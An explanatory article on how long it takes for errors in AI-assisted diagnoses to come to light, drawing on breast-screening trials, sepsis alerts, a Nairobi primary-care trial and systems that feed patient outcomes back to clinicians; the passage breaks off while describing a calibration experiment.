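# Late patient outcomes and the tracing of misdiagnoses to earlier AI-assisted decisions

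## From an AI recommendation to a patient's outcome

Diagnostic AI is software that takes in a patient's images, measurements or notes and returns a finding, a risk score or a comment about what may be wrong. In most uses a clinician still makes the diagnosis after seeing the software's output, so the diagnosis is an AI-assisted decision. Some of these decisions prove right or wrong within an hour. For many others the evidence comes from the patient's later course, such as a new symptom, a second scan or a biopsy, and a different doctor may record it at a different site. The outcome lag is the time between a diagnostic decision and the first evidence that shows whether it was right. It can last from days to years, and for some patients the evidence never comes.

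### Where the software enters the decision

Most authorised medical AI works on images. *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (Applied Radiation Oncology, 2026) reports 1,039 imaging tools on the US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI devices, nearly 80% of the total. Imaging software can sort a radiologist's worklist before anyone has looked at the images. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest CT that moves to the top of the list because the software flags a possible clot in the lung. The software can also mark suspicious spots while the radiologist reads the images.

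MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial with 105,934 women, used AI for both purposes (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Traditionally, two radiologists read every mammogram, according to Lund University. In the trial's AI group, the software first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Under a rule like this, a low score removes the second reader before the radiologist has opened the image.

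Risk scores and alerts draw on the medical record. A sepsis alert, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, combines vital signs, laboratory results, medication and nursing notes. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (2026) describes its purpose as catching patients before they visibly deteriorate. The alert arrives unrequested, and the nurse or doctor who gets it may not have been thinking about sepsis. It often changes the timing of treatment. In a Thai trial summarised in the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. The quality of alerts varies a lot. Abdelqader and colleagues cite an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had installed. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis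 while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations.

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can comment on the consultation itself. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses one called AI Consult inside its electronic record. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The model checks the record each time the clinician leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis. It returns green for no concern, yellow for advice that the clinician may open or ignore, and red for a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The clinician therefore commits to an answer before seeing the AI's comment. Penda first tried running the check when the patient moved on to the laboratory or pharmacy, but this was too late because clinicians had often explained the plan by then and found it awkward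 to take back.

The clinician makes the final decision with all of these tools. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician's new role as a reviewer who accepts, rejects or revises what the software produced. A decision against the AI's output is called an override, and in practice it can be partial. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert review of 1,000 red alerts from AI Consult. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Anyone reviewing one of those 573 consultations after a bad outcome has to work out which part of the advice the clinician followed.

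### A low score and a later cancer

In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman has a routine mammogram at her local hospital, which screens women every two years. The AI tool scores it 3 out of 10, which counts as low risk, and marks nothing. Because the score is low, only one radiologist reads the images. He sees nothing suspicious either, and the woman gets a letter with a normal result. Fourteen months after the mammogram, she feels a lump. She has moved by then, so a different hospital takes the new images and the biopsy, and its pathologist finds breast cancer.

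This is an interval cancer, one found after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due. The details so far don't establish whether the AI and the radiologist both missed it. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) ran an AI tool on the earlier screening images for 46 interval cancers from a Norwegian screening programme. Three radiologists then re-read the images, knowing where the cancer had been found. The tool gave 19 of the 46 a low score (1 to 7). In 12 of those 19, the radiologists found nothing at the cancer site that would have justified calling the woman back. Six others showed faint or unspecific signs, and in one the cancer was obvious.

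The numbers are small and come from one centre. The original readers worked without AI, so the study cannot show how a low score affects a radiologist's attention. Still, it suggests that cases like the invented one more often involve a cancer with no actionable sign on the image than an obvious mistake.

### How the news gets back

Several things have to happen before the first radiologist learns about the cancer, and any of them can fail.

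1. The cancer has to cause a symptom, or some other test has to pick it up. A slow tumour may do neither for years.
2. The woman has to go back to a doctor. She may wait, because she has a letter that says she is fine, or she may die of something else first.
3. The doctor has to order the right test and not put the lump down to a harmless cyst.
4. The test has to confirm the diagnosis. A biopsy needle can miss the tumour.
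5. Someone has to tell the first radiologist, and in enough detail that he can find the old examination and the AI score that went with it.

If each of the five steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, news of the patient's outcome would arrive in about one in three cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% figure is made up, and real steps are not independent, but a series of fairly reliable steps can still form an unreliable channel.

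How a missed cancer is found depends heavily on who the patient is. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) followed up 18 cancers found after a negative screen in patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The AI tool had scored eight of them low. Eight of the 18 were found as lumps and one by accident on a chest CT. The other nine were found on the extra MRI scans that high-risk patients receive, and would presumably have stayed hidden for longer without them. The woman in the invented case does not get these scans and has to find the lump herself.

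The last step has a long record of failure. In 2008 the Boston physician Gordon Schiff called diagnosis a largely open-loop system, meaning that clinicians have no systematic way to find out how their diagnoses turned out, according to HealthDay's *Physicians Lack Feedback on Accuracy of Diagnoses*. With AI, the score can get lost too. The second hospital may not know who read the first mammogram, let alone that it came with an AI score of 3.

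### What counts as wrong

A misdiagnosis is a diagnosis that does not match the condition the patient had at the time. It may name the wrong disease, report a disease that is not there (a false positive) or overlook one that is. A missed diagnosis, or false negative, is a narrower term for cases where the disease was present and detectable but the clinician recorded it as absent. A disease that could not have been detected therefore does not count as missed. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a standard US reference, repeats the term "unavoidable misdiagnosis" for a wrong diagnosis that did not result from a failure in the diagnostic process.

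Definitions of diagnostic error differ on this point. The National Academies count any failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's problem, or to communicate it to the patient. Another common definition, included in the overview *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), covers only missed opportunities to make the right diagnosis on the evidence available. If the woman's tumour was present but invisible in March, her normal result would probably be an error under the first definition but would not be under the second.

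Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test or reader identifies. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct. Suppose 80 of 10,000 women screened have breast cancer. Radiologists working with AI call back 300 women, of whom 60 have cancer. Sensitivity is 60/80, or 75%, and positive predictive value is 60/300, or 20%. In the MASAI trial, Gommers and colleagues found a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) reports that the positive predictive value of a callback in the same trial rose from 24.8% to 28.3%.

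The outcome lag delays sensitivity much more than positive predictive value. The 300 women who are called back have further tests soon afterwards, so positive predictive value is available early. The 20 women with an undetected cancer are among the 9,700 who got a normal result, and nobody can calculate sensitivity properly until they come back.

Labels require a similar wait. A label is the answer that developers attach to a past case when they train or test a model, such as "cancer" or "no cancer" for an old mammogram. *Breast cancer risk assessment for screening* (2025) counted a woman as a cancer-free example only if she had stayed free of the disease for at least two years after the image. If the follow-up had ended after 12 months, the woman in the invented case would have been labeled "no cancer".

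### A wrong diagnosis and a bad outcome

Many diagnostic errors do little or no harm, because symptoms often clear up even when the diagnosis is wrong. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, reviewed the records of 347 patients in Swiss hospitals and found a diagnostic error in 52. Of those 52 patients, nine suffered no harm, eight minor harm and 35 (67%) moderate or major harm. In English general practice, where patients are less ill, the corresponding share was 37% in *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (2021). Anyone who looks for an AI tool's mistakes only among patients who got worse will therefore miss many of them, including some that could harm other patients.

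A doctor can also diagnose an aggressive cancer correctly and promptly, and the patient can still die of it. Overdiagnosis is the correct diagnosis of a disease that would never have troubled the patient, and the National Academies keep it separate from error. Overdiagnosed patients do very well after treatment, which makes the test look useful even though it didn't help them.

A later diagnosis does not prove that an earlier one was wrong. Zwaan and Singh (2015), in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, imagine a patient with a cough and a mild fever who is diagnosed with influenza on day 1 and pneumonia on day 3. The first doctor may have missed a sign in the lungs, or the pneumonia may not have developed yet. They also discuss a woman with abdominal pain whose doctor considered a bowel obstruction but decided to treat constipation first and spare her a CT scan. She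 came back the next day with an obstruction. Most of the experts who debated the case thought that whether this was an error depended on how likely an obstruction had seemed on the first day, which is hard to judge fairly once the answer is known.

Studies of AI Consult found the same gap between diagnosis and outcome among thousands of patients. Korom and colleagues, several of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, studied the tool, which used an OpenAI model. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. Yet 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said at follow-up that they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 9,691 patients. Clinicians with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of recording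 an appropriate diagnosis. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the control group's. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial's results are compatible with a modest benefit, but so few treatments failed in either group that outcomes at two weeks are rather weak evidence of whether the diagnoses were right.

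### What a late outcome can still correct

If news of the woman's cancer reaches the first hospital, the radiologist can use it to adjust how much he trusts a low score. Whoever tracks the tool's accuracy has to decide whether the March examination still counts as a correct negative, and may have to lower the sensitivity figure. The developer can change the label from "no cancer" to "cancer" before training the next version. For the 14 months before the news arrives, all of them work from a record that treats the March reading as correct.

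A screening tool scores tens of thousands of mammograms, so one cancer found late should not much change anyone's view of the tool, but a run of them should. But Abdelqader and colleagues write that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated once they are in use, so a hospital may have nobody responsible for noticing the run.

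## How long a wrong diagnosis stays hidden

In the invented case, 14 months passed between the normal mammogram and the lump. A patient sent home from an emergency department with an undetected stroke may return the next night. The delay depends mostly on how fast the untreated disease progresses, and partly on whether anyone orders another test in the meantime. Most of the figures come from diagnoses that doctors made without AI. They should still apply roughly to AI-assisted decisions, because a missed blood clot progresses the same way whether or not the doctor used AI, though an AI tool may change which clots are missed.

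### Days for strokes, clots and infections

Researchers usually measure these lags by starting with patients in hospital for a disease and looking back for an earlier visit at which a doctor sent the same patient home with a different diagnosis. In *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* (2014), Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues did this for 187,188 stroke admissions in nine US states. In 2,243 cases (1.2%), an emergency department had discharged the patient within the previous 30 days with a diagnosis of harmless dizziness or headache. These visits clustered in the few days before the stroke admission, and the risk was highest in the first 48 hours after discharge.

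Visits for back or abdominal pain, which are rarely related to stroke, were spread evenly across the 30 days. Coincidental dizziness visits should have been spread evenly too, so the clustering of dizziness visits is good evidence that most of the 2,243 were missed strokes. Counting every earlier visit with a non-stroke diagnosis raises the total to 23,809 (12.7%), but that figure includes many coincidences.

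*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic delay in pulmonary embolism* (van Maanen, Trinks-Roerdink and colleagues, 2022) pooled 12 studies and found that the average time from first symptom to diagnosis of a clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism) was 6.3 days. Between 18% and 38% of patients waited more than a week. This delay doesn't quite match the outcome lag, because it includes time before the patient saw a doctor and can occur without a wrong diagnosis. One of the reviewed studies, with 128 patients in general practice, measured the delay from first contact with the GP and found that 26% waited more than a week.

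Researchers studying infections tend to choose a time window in advance. *Risk factors associated with return sepsis admission following emergency department discharge* counted emergency patients in San Diego who returned with sepsis within seven days. Marco, Snoad and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis Among Hospitalized Patients*, looked back 30 days from the sepsis diagnosis. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* used a nine-day window for a range of emergency conditions, with checks at 14 and 30 days and daily rates out to 90 days.

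A longer window between the first visit and the admission captures more late returns but also more unrelated visits. The nine-day study left out visits on the day of the admission or the day before because many of these are transfers between hospitals, but this can exclude the fastest returns. An infection can also turn into sepsis after a correct diagnosis.

### Months or years for cancers

Around 30% of cancers in women who attend screening are interval cancers, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Some grow quickly after the examination, some do not show on a mammogram, and radiologists miss the rest. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening images for 119 interval cancers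 from a Swiss programme. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in 37 (31%).

Published lags for cancer depend heavily on how long researchers kept counting cases. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reported a median of 239 days, but its one-year cut-off excluded lags longer than a year. Programmes that screen every two years typically count interval cancers for 24 months. A tumour that the radiologist missed and that causes no symptoms in that time may be found at the next screening round. The programme then correctly records it as a cancer found by screening, and the earlier miss never enters the interval cancer figures.

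### Why false alarms come to light first

A false alarm usually leads to a follow-up test that refutes it, as when a patient is called back after breast screening. After a missed diagnosis, testing stops, so new evidence appears only when the disease itself produces it or someone orders a test for another reason.

Norwegian screening data illustrate how false alarms can come to light sooner than cancers that screening did not catch. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers 117,709 examinations that radiologists had read without AI. Follow-up assessments identified 3,071 false alarms among them, while the 200 interval cancers took up to 24 months to appear. The assessments can also miss cancers, and the Norwegian definition of an interval cancer includes those that doctors diagnose 6 to 24 months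 after a callback that found nothing.

Some false alarms go unnoticed, mainly when clinicians treat a suspected disease without testing for it. A patient who never had the disease gets better, and the recovery looks like a cure. In the Nairobi trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues counted 59 patients prescribed malaria drugs, 10 of whom had not had a malaria test. If any of those 10 had a passing virus instead, the drugs would have appeared to work.

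### Misses that never come to light

A missed diagnosis can stay hidden simply because the patient recovers. A minor stroke can pass without lasting disability, and the diagnosis of a harmless condition then looks correct to patient and doctor. Newman-Toker and colleagues note that their method could not count these cases, because it needed a second hospital visit to find the first error. They also could not count a patient who tore an artery in the neck, went home with a headache diagnosis and had a stroke on day 31, just after their 30-day window.

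A patient can also die before anyone corrects the diagnosis. *Diagnostic spectrum of unplanned acute hospital admissions within 30 days* began with 6,460 people aged 65 or over whose emergency department records had a vertigo code. Twelve died within 30 days. Four of them had no recorded hospital admission and died on days 4, 7, 15 and 26. A search for missed strokes that relied on readmissions would overlook any stroke among those four. Without an autopsy, there may be no evidence to check the original diagnosis against.

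Other patients go to a different hospital. *Real-world performance* followed women through their own institution's electronic record, so a woman who went elsewhere about a lump could count as cancer-free unless her diagnosis reached that record.

Many patients never get the test. In the Nairobi trial, clinicians across both groups classified 3,025 patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes and tested 166 of them, about one in 18. Diabetes can go unnoticed for a long time, and the clinics had no test result for the other 2,859 patients that could have shown that a decision to do nothing was wrong.

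When only some patients get the test that would confirm or refute the diagnosis, the accuracy figures suffer from verification bias. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dizziness in the emergency department and risk of stroke*, pooled studies of dizzy patients and found that the share with a stroke depended strongly on how researchers had looked for it:

- 2.4% in four studies that relied on diagnosis codes or discharge summaries alone
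- 5.5% in 15 studies that used clinical follow-up, record reviews or similar checks
- 24% in two studies in which every patient had an MRI scan

Hidden strokes probably don't explain the whole tenfold gap. The two MRI studies had only 210 patients in total, and those patients may have been sicker to begin with. But most hospitals scan a far smaller share of patients. In one US study in the review, 27% of 20,795 patients had imaging.

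An AI tool can cause verification bias if doctors use its output to choose who gets the confirmatory test. Suppose 1,000 dizzy patients include 100 with a stroke. The AI flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 others. Doctors scan every flagged patient and a tenth of the rest. The scans confirm the 80 flagged strokes and find two of the 20 that the AI missed. Anyone who counts only the scanned patients gets a sensitivity of 80/82, or 98%, although the true figure is 80%.

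The same records make the AI look much worse than it is at clearing healthy patients. Of the 171 scanned patients without a stroke, the AI did not flag 81, or 47%, while the true figure is 90%. Waiting longer would help only if the other 18 strokes eventually led to a scan or another hospital visit.

### A five-year wait for MASAI

The MASAI researchers could not report their main result until hidden cancers had time to appear. Gommers and colleagues randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. All of them had completed two years of follow-up by December 2025, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The Lancet published the results in January 2026, four years and nine months after the first woman entered the trial.

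Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 (82 cancers), compared with 1.76 per 1,000 (93 cancers) for women screened without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues had designed the trial to test non-inferiority, meaning that the interval cancer rate with AI should not exceed the standard rate by more than 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval therefore had to be below 1.20, and at 1.18 it narrowly met that requirement.

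The confidence interval also includes 1, meaning no difference, and ranges from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Many reports nevertheless presented the 12% difference as an effect of the AI. AusDoc reported in its headline that AI cut interval cancers by 12%, and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) quoted a radiologist who called the reduction clinically relevant. The 12% figure is correct (82 cancers versus 93), but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly describes the difference as nonsignificant.

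Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, led with a different number, a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers. That figure is based on 75 cancers compared with 89, a difference that Gommers and colleagues report only descriptively.

By a standard sample-size calculation, a trial would need about 1,900 interval cancers to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction in their rate. At MASAI's rates, it would have to enroll more than a million women.

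The trial's rise in sensitivity, by contrast, was statistically significant (p = 0.031). The sensitivity calculation counts interval cancers as misses. The position paper reports detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, so most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening and only a minor part from fewer interval cancers afterwards.

AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. If standard reading would have missed all the extra cancers and they would all have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 1.4 per 1,000. Even at the most favourable end of the confidence interval, the fall was only about 0.6. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have caused no symptoms before the next screening, and some might never have caused any. The expert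 panel thinks overdiagnosis is the less likely explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive. Results from later screening rounds would be better evidence than tumour size.

When MASAI's results were published, the software it tested was more than four and a half years past its US clearance, and its successor had been available to clinics for about a year. Hall identifies the tested version as Transpara 1.7.0, which the FDA cleared for sale on 2 June 2021, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2021). The FDA's clearance letter for the successor, version 2.1.0, is dated 25 November 2024 (FDA, 2024).

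Larsen and colleagues ran both generations of the software on the Norwegian images. The older one gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. The update raised 23 of the 200 interval cancers to the top score and dropped 24 others from it. So there is little reason to think the newer version would have caught many more of the cancers that surface late, although nobody used either score to make a decision in that study. The older generation was still in clinical use in March 2024, when the US hospital in the *Real-world performance* study introduced version 1.7.4.

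### Two weeks in Nairobi

Primary care trials can report much sooner when they measure short-term outcomes. In Nairobi, Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, rather than patients, at 16 Penda Health clinics. Clinical officers complete a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. In the trial, 52 worked with AI Consult and 51 without it. The researchers enrolled patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025, and Nature Medicine published the results on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

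Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two family physicians, who also didn't know the patient's group, independently reviewed each reported event.

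Treatment failed for about 2% of patients in each group, with no significant difference. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the control group, a difference that could also be due to chance.

The trial was too small to detect anything but a large effect. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Bilal Mateen, a co-author, estimated that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. That is about 14 times as many as took part.

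Two weeks is a sensible window for many of these patients, since 60% had a fever or an infection, but it is far too short for others. One of the clinical officers, Vyonne Njeri, told the reporter about a four-month-old boy she had seen a few months earlier with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. The tool prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high, and she heard a murmur. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the prompt, she said, the boy would have gone home. A phone call on day 14 might then have recorded a cold that had cleared up, and the visit would have counted as a success.

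High blood pressure poses the same problem on a larger scale. Clinicians newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of eligible patients in the AI group and 5.5% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. If the tool led clinicians to overlook some cases, or helped them avoid some false diagnoses, hardly any of the consequences would show within 14 days. Agweyu and colleagues say that follow-up may have been too short to capture later effects.

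The trial's short follow-up kept its results fairly current. It tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, which was about 13 months old at publication. MASAI's software was much older by the time its results were published, but its two-year follow-up gave missed cancers time to appear. An interval cancer is also much stronger evidence about the original reading than a lingering cough is about a primary care diagnosis.

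### What a hospital knows after 6, 12 and 24 months

Suppose a hospital screens 20,000 women with the help of an AI tool, and 100 of them have a detectable breast cancer. The radiologists find 75 and miss 25, so the true sensitivity is 75%. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites a slightly lower sensitivity, 70–72%, for the German screening programme in 2011–2016.

Of the missed cancers, 20% surface within 6 months, 50% within 12 and 90% within 24. The hospital learns of 80% of these. The other women go to a different hospital, and nobody informs the first one.

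| Time since screening | Misses that have surfaced | Misses the hospital knows of | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 | 4 | 75/79 = 95% |
| 12 months | 12.5 | 10 | 75/85 = 88% |
| 24 months | 22.5 | 18 | 75/93 = 81% |

The halves are averages. The general formula is:

known misses = true misses × share surfaced × share reported back

At 12 months, for example, this gives 25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 10. Apparent sensitivity is the number of cancers found divided by the total of cancers found and known misses. It falls from 95% to 81% over the two years, although the tool and the radiologists have performed no differently. If the hospital installed a new version of the software after 18 months, then at the two-year mark the first version would have an apparent sensitivity of 81% and the new one 95%, even if they were equally good.

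Waiting longer corrects only part of the error. Even if all 25 misses were eventually discovered, the hospital would hear about only 20, and the apparent sensitivity would settle at 75/95, or 79%. Correcting the rest would require better reporting between hospitals.

All the cancers in this cohort were detectable, but many of the interval cancers a real hospital hears about would resemble the 82 Swiss cases with no visible sign on the earlier mammogram. The hospital would have to re-read the old images to decide which cancers had been missed.

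In principle, the hospital can use the formula in reverse to estimate the total number of misses. Dividing the four misses known at 6 months by 0.2 × 0.8 gives the correct total of 25. But the hospital would need to know both shares, and four is a small number. By chance alone, the count at 6 months could easily be anywhere from one to eight, which would put the estimated total between about 6 and 50, and the sensitivity between 92% and 60%.

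## How clinicians learn what happened to their patients

In the calculation above, the hospital heard of 80% of the missed cancers that surfaced. An individual doctor probably hears of far fewer. *I never hear what happens, even if they die* (Lavoie, Plint and Clifford, 2009) reports that 97.3% of the emergency physicians surveyed wanted more information about their patients' outcomes. Wahba, who led quality improvement at a Saskatchewan emergency department, cited the same research as showing that physicians actively sought the outcome 7.5% of the time and received it without asking 10% of the time. Wahba added these together and doubted that Toyota would have done so well with feedback on only 17.5% of its product.

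### Return visits, chart lists and complaints

Clinicians learn much of what happened to their patients by chance. For example, a patient with a missed pneumonia may come back to the same emergency department, and a colleague mentions it to the doctor who sent her home. Butler, Taft and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 emergency clinicians in Utah for *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, and one said that they often got no feedback unless the patient "bounced back" in this way. Some hospitals rely less on chance by sending physicians reports of return visits. *The use of outcome feedback by emergency medicine physicians* describes such a system at three emergency departments, where 83% of the physicians who answered a survey said they often reviewed their reports. However, only 40 of 81 answered, and they were probably more interested in the reports than those who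 didn't.

Doctors who aren't told what happened to a patient have to find out themselves. Strauss, Morgan and colleagues surveyed 24 emergency physicians at Johns Hopkins for *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* (2022). Twenty learned about outcomes by looking up patients' charts, seven by email, five by phone and four in person. Case conferences on deaths and complications played little part. One physician carried a paper list but could track only a couple of patients per shift. Another left notes unsigned so that the charts would stay in the electronic work queue.

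When clinicians choose which patients to put on these lists, they tend to pick those who already seemed difficult or at high risk, as Strauss and colleagues point out. A doctor who confidently diagnoses a harmless headache has no reason to add the patient, so doctors are least likely to discover the errors that would surprise them most.

Ambulance crews learn even less about their patients' outcomes, because they leave after handing the patient over. Kästner, Lücker and colleagues (2025), in *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback*, surveyed 428 ambulance staff and emergency physicians in Germany. Almost a third received no feedback on their work. Among emergency physicians, 57.5% at least occasionally learned how treatment continued in hospital, compared with 14% to 29% in the other professional groups. Nearly all of those who found out did so by asking hospital staff.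 Eaton-Williams, Mold and Magnusson (2020), in *Exploring paramedic perceptions of feedback using a phenomenological approach*, interviewed eight English paramedics, one of whom took the absence of complaints as the only sign of doing the job well.

Radiologists who recommend a biopsy are better informed, because the pathologist's report confirms or refutes their suspicion. The breast radiologists interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* considered comparing their readings with pathology results the gold standard. They could also review missed cancers, but only if they had access to the files. Meetings where several specialties discuss a patient can also expose a radiologist's mistake, according to *Feedback in radiology* (Rockall, Visser and colleagues, 2025). In the invented case, though, the woman would be discussed at the second hospital's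 meeting, and the radiologist who read her mammogram may not hear about it because they work at the first.

Complaints are a poor way for clinicians to learn what happened to their patients. Rockall and colleagues cite a European hospital that received 14.4 written complaints per 100,000 radiology procedures over nine years, or about one in 7,000. Many of these concerned waiting times or communication.

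### LOOP, an outcome list for emergency physicians

Strauss and colleagues developed LOOP (Linking Outcomes Of Patients) to replace these private lists. It works in four steps:

1. Every day, a reporting server receives an extract of the hospital's electronic records.
2. A program searches the extract for events that followed an emergency visit. It uses the record's own fields and timestamps to assign each visit to a clinician. An emergency clinician and a data analyst had checked the program against patient charts.
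3. The results go to a display that shows each clinician how many of their patients had each outcome. It also lists every patient they treated, including those they had no reason to worry about.
4. The clinician can filter the list, open a patient's chart or email a colleague about the case.

The tested version shows three outcomes: death in hospital, a move to a higher level of care within 24 hours of leaving the emergency department, and a return to the department within 72 hours of discharge. Most of the 24 physicians surveyed wanted these, and hospitals record them reliably. Fourteen also wanted to know when the hospital discharge diagnosis differed from the one made in the emergency department, but this version doesn't show that. A physician can therefore see that a patient came back, but has to open the chart to find out whether the diagnosis was wrong.

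The 72-hour window works fairly well for missed strokes because the risk is highest in the first two days. A patient's return on day five does not count, and a visit to an unconnected hospital would presumably not appear either.

Twelve emergency clinicians tried LOOP in sessions of 30 to 45 minutes. They had been spending a median of 1.5 hours a week following up on patients, and 11 of them were not keen to keep using their existing method. With LOOP, they found all three outcomes for the previous 30 days in a median of about one minute. They had earlier underestimated deaths and overestimated moves to a higher level of care. They complained about the layout and ran into some display errors, but rated their willingness to recommend LOOP at 9.5 out of 10.

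This design and usability study is good evidence that a hospital can cheaply deliver patient outcomes to the right clinician. Strauss and colleagues did not test whether clinicians would keep using LOOP after the novelty wore off, or whether it improved their practice, including their diagnoses. The study had no comparison group, and all 12 users worked in one health system.

Butler and colleagues built Dx-Connect, a tool that compares the emergency diagnosis with the chest imaging report and the discharge diagnosis, though only for pneumonia. Across the department, 65% of patients with an emergency diagnosis of pneumonia had a chest image that supported it, but only 26% had pneumonia as a discharge diagnosis. The other 74% were not necessarily errors, because emergency clinicians often treat a possible pneumonia to be safe, and the discharge diagnosis can itself be wrong.

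### Three weeks in Dublin, up to six months in Britain

The outcome lag ends when the evidence appears, but the clinician may hear about it much later. Patton and Menzies (2019), in *Meeting Abstracts*, describe a service that a Dublin emergency department set up for ambulance crews. Crew members filled in a request form, and a doctor looked up the case and phoned them. Feedback came an average of 23 days after the patient's arrival, with a range of 0 to 108 days. Crews heard back within two weeks for 37% of requests and within six weeks for 83%.

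They made 282 requests in a year, covering 1.6% of the 17,469 patients who arrived by ambulance. Each request took about 10 minutes to research and another four or five to discuss by phone. At that rate, feedback on every ambulance patient would take more than 4,000 hours a year, the work of at least two full-time staff.

The Dublin delay is typical. Wilson, Janes and colleagues surveyed 40 British feedback schemes in *Feedback for Emergency Ambulance Staff* (2023) and found a median lag of 21 days. Most schemes provided feedback only on request, and 12 had closed or paused. One popular scheme lasted only six months because its lead had to collect the forms, contact the hospital clinicians and email the answers by hand.

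Another scheme sent crews feedback on a rarely performed procedure one to six months afterwards. Its lead worried that feedback so late might be "a waste of time". All four recipients interviewed had already asked around about their patient, but they still remembered the case because the procedure was so rare, and the written feedback included details about the injuries that they had not known. A paramedic would be much less likely to remember a routine headache after six months. A radiologist probably won't remember one normal mammogram among thousands either, but can at least reopen the images.

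Nobody seems to know how quickly feedback has to arrive to be useful. In the German survey, 79% of those who answered the question wanted the diagnosis as soon as possible, and another 17% would accept two weeks. An English scheme, described in *Facilitated hospital-to-pre-hospital feedback for professional development (PHEM Feedback)*, had a 14-day target, chosen on practical grounds without evidence for that figure. How much a fixed delay matters also depends on the disease. A 23-day wait for the news is almost the entire delay if a stroke patient returns the next night, but it adds about 5% if the outcome takes 14 months to appear.

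### Two experiments on confidence

Outcome feedback should in theory improve calibration, the match between how confident doctors are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated doctor knows when to order another test or ask for a second opinion.

In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (2021), Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues randomly assigned 69 trainee GPs in Rotterdam to two groups. All the trainees diagnosed the same 12 written cases and rated their confidence in each diagnosis. After each case, 34 trainees saw the correct diagnosis next to their own, while the other 35 went straight to the next case. The cases were hard, with an average accuracy score of 0.42 out of 1.

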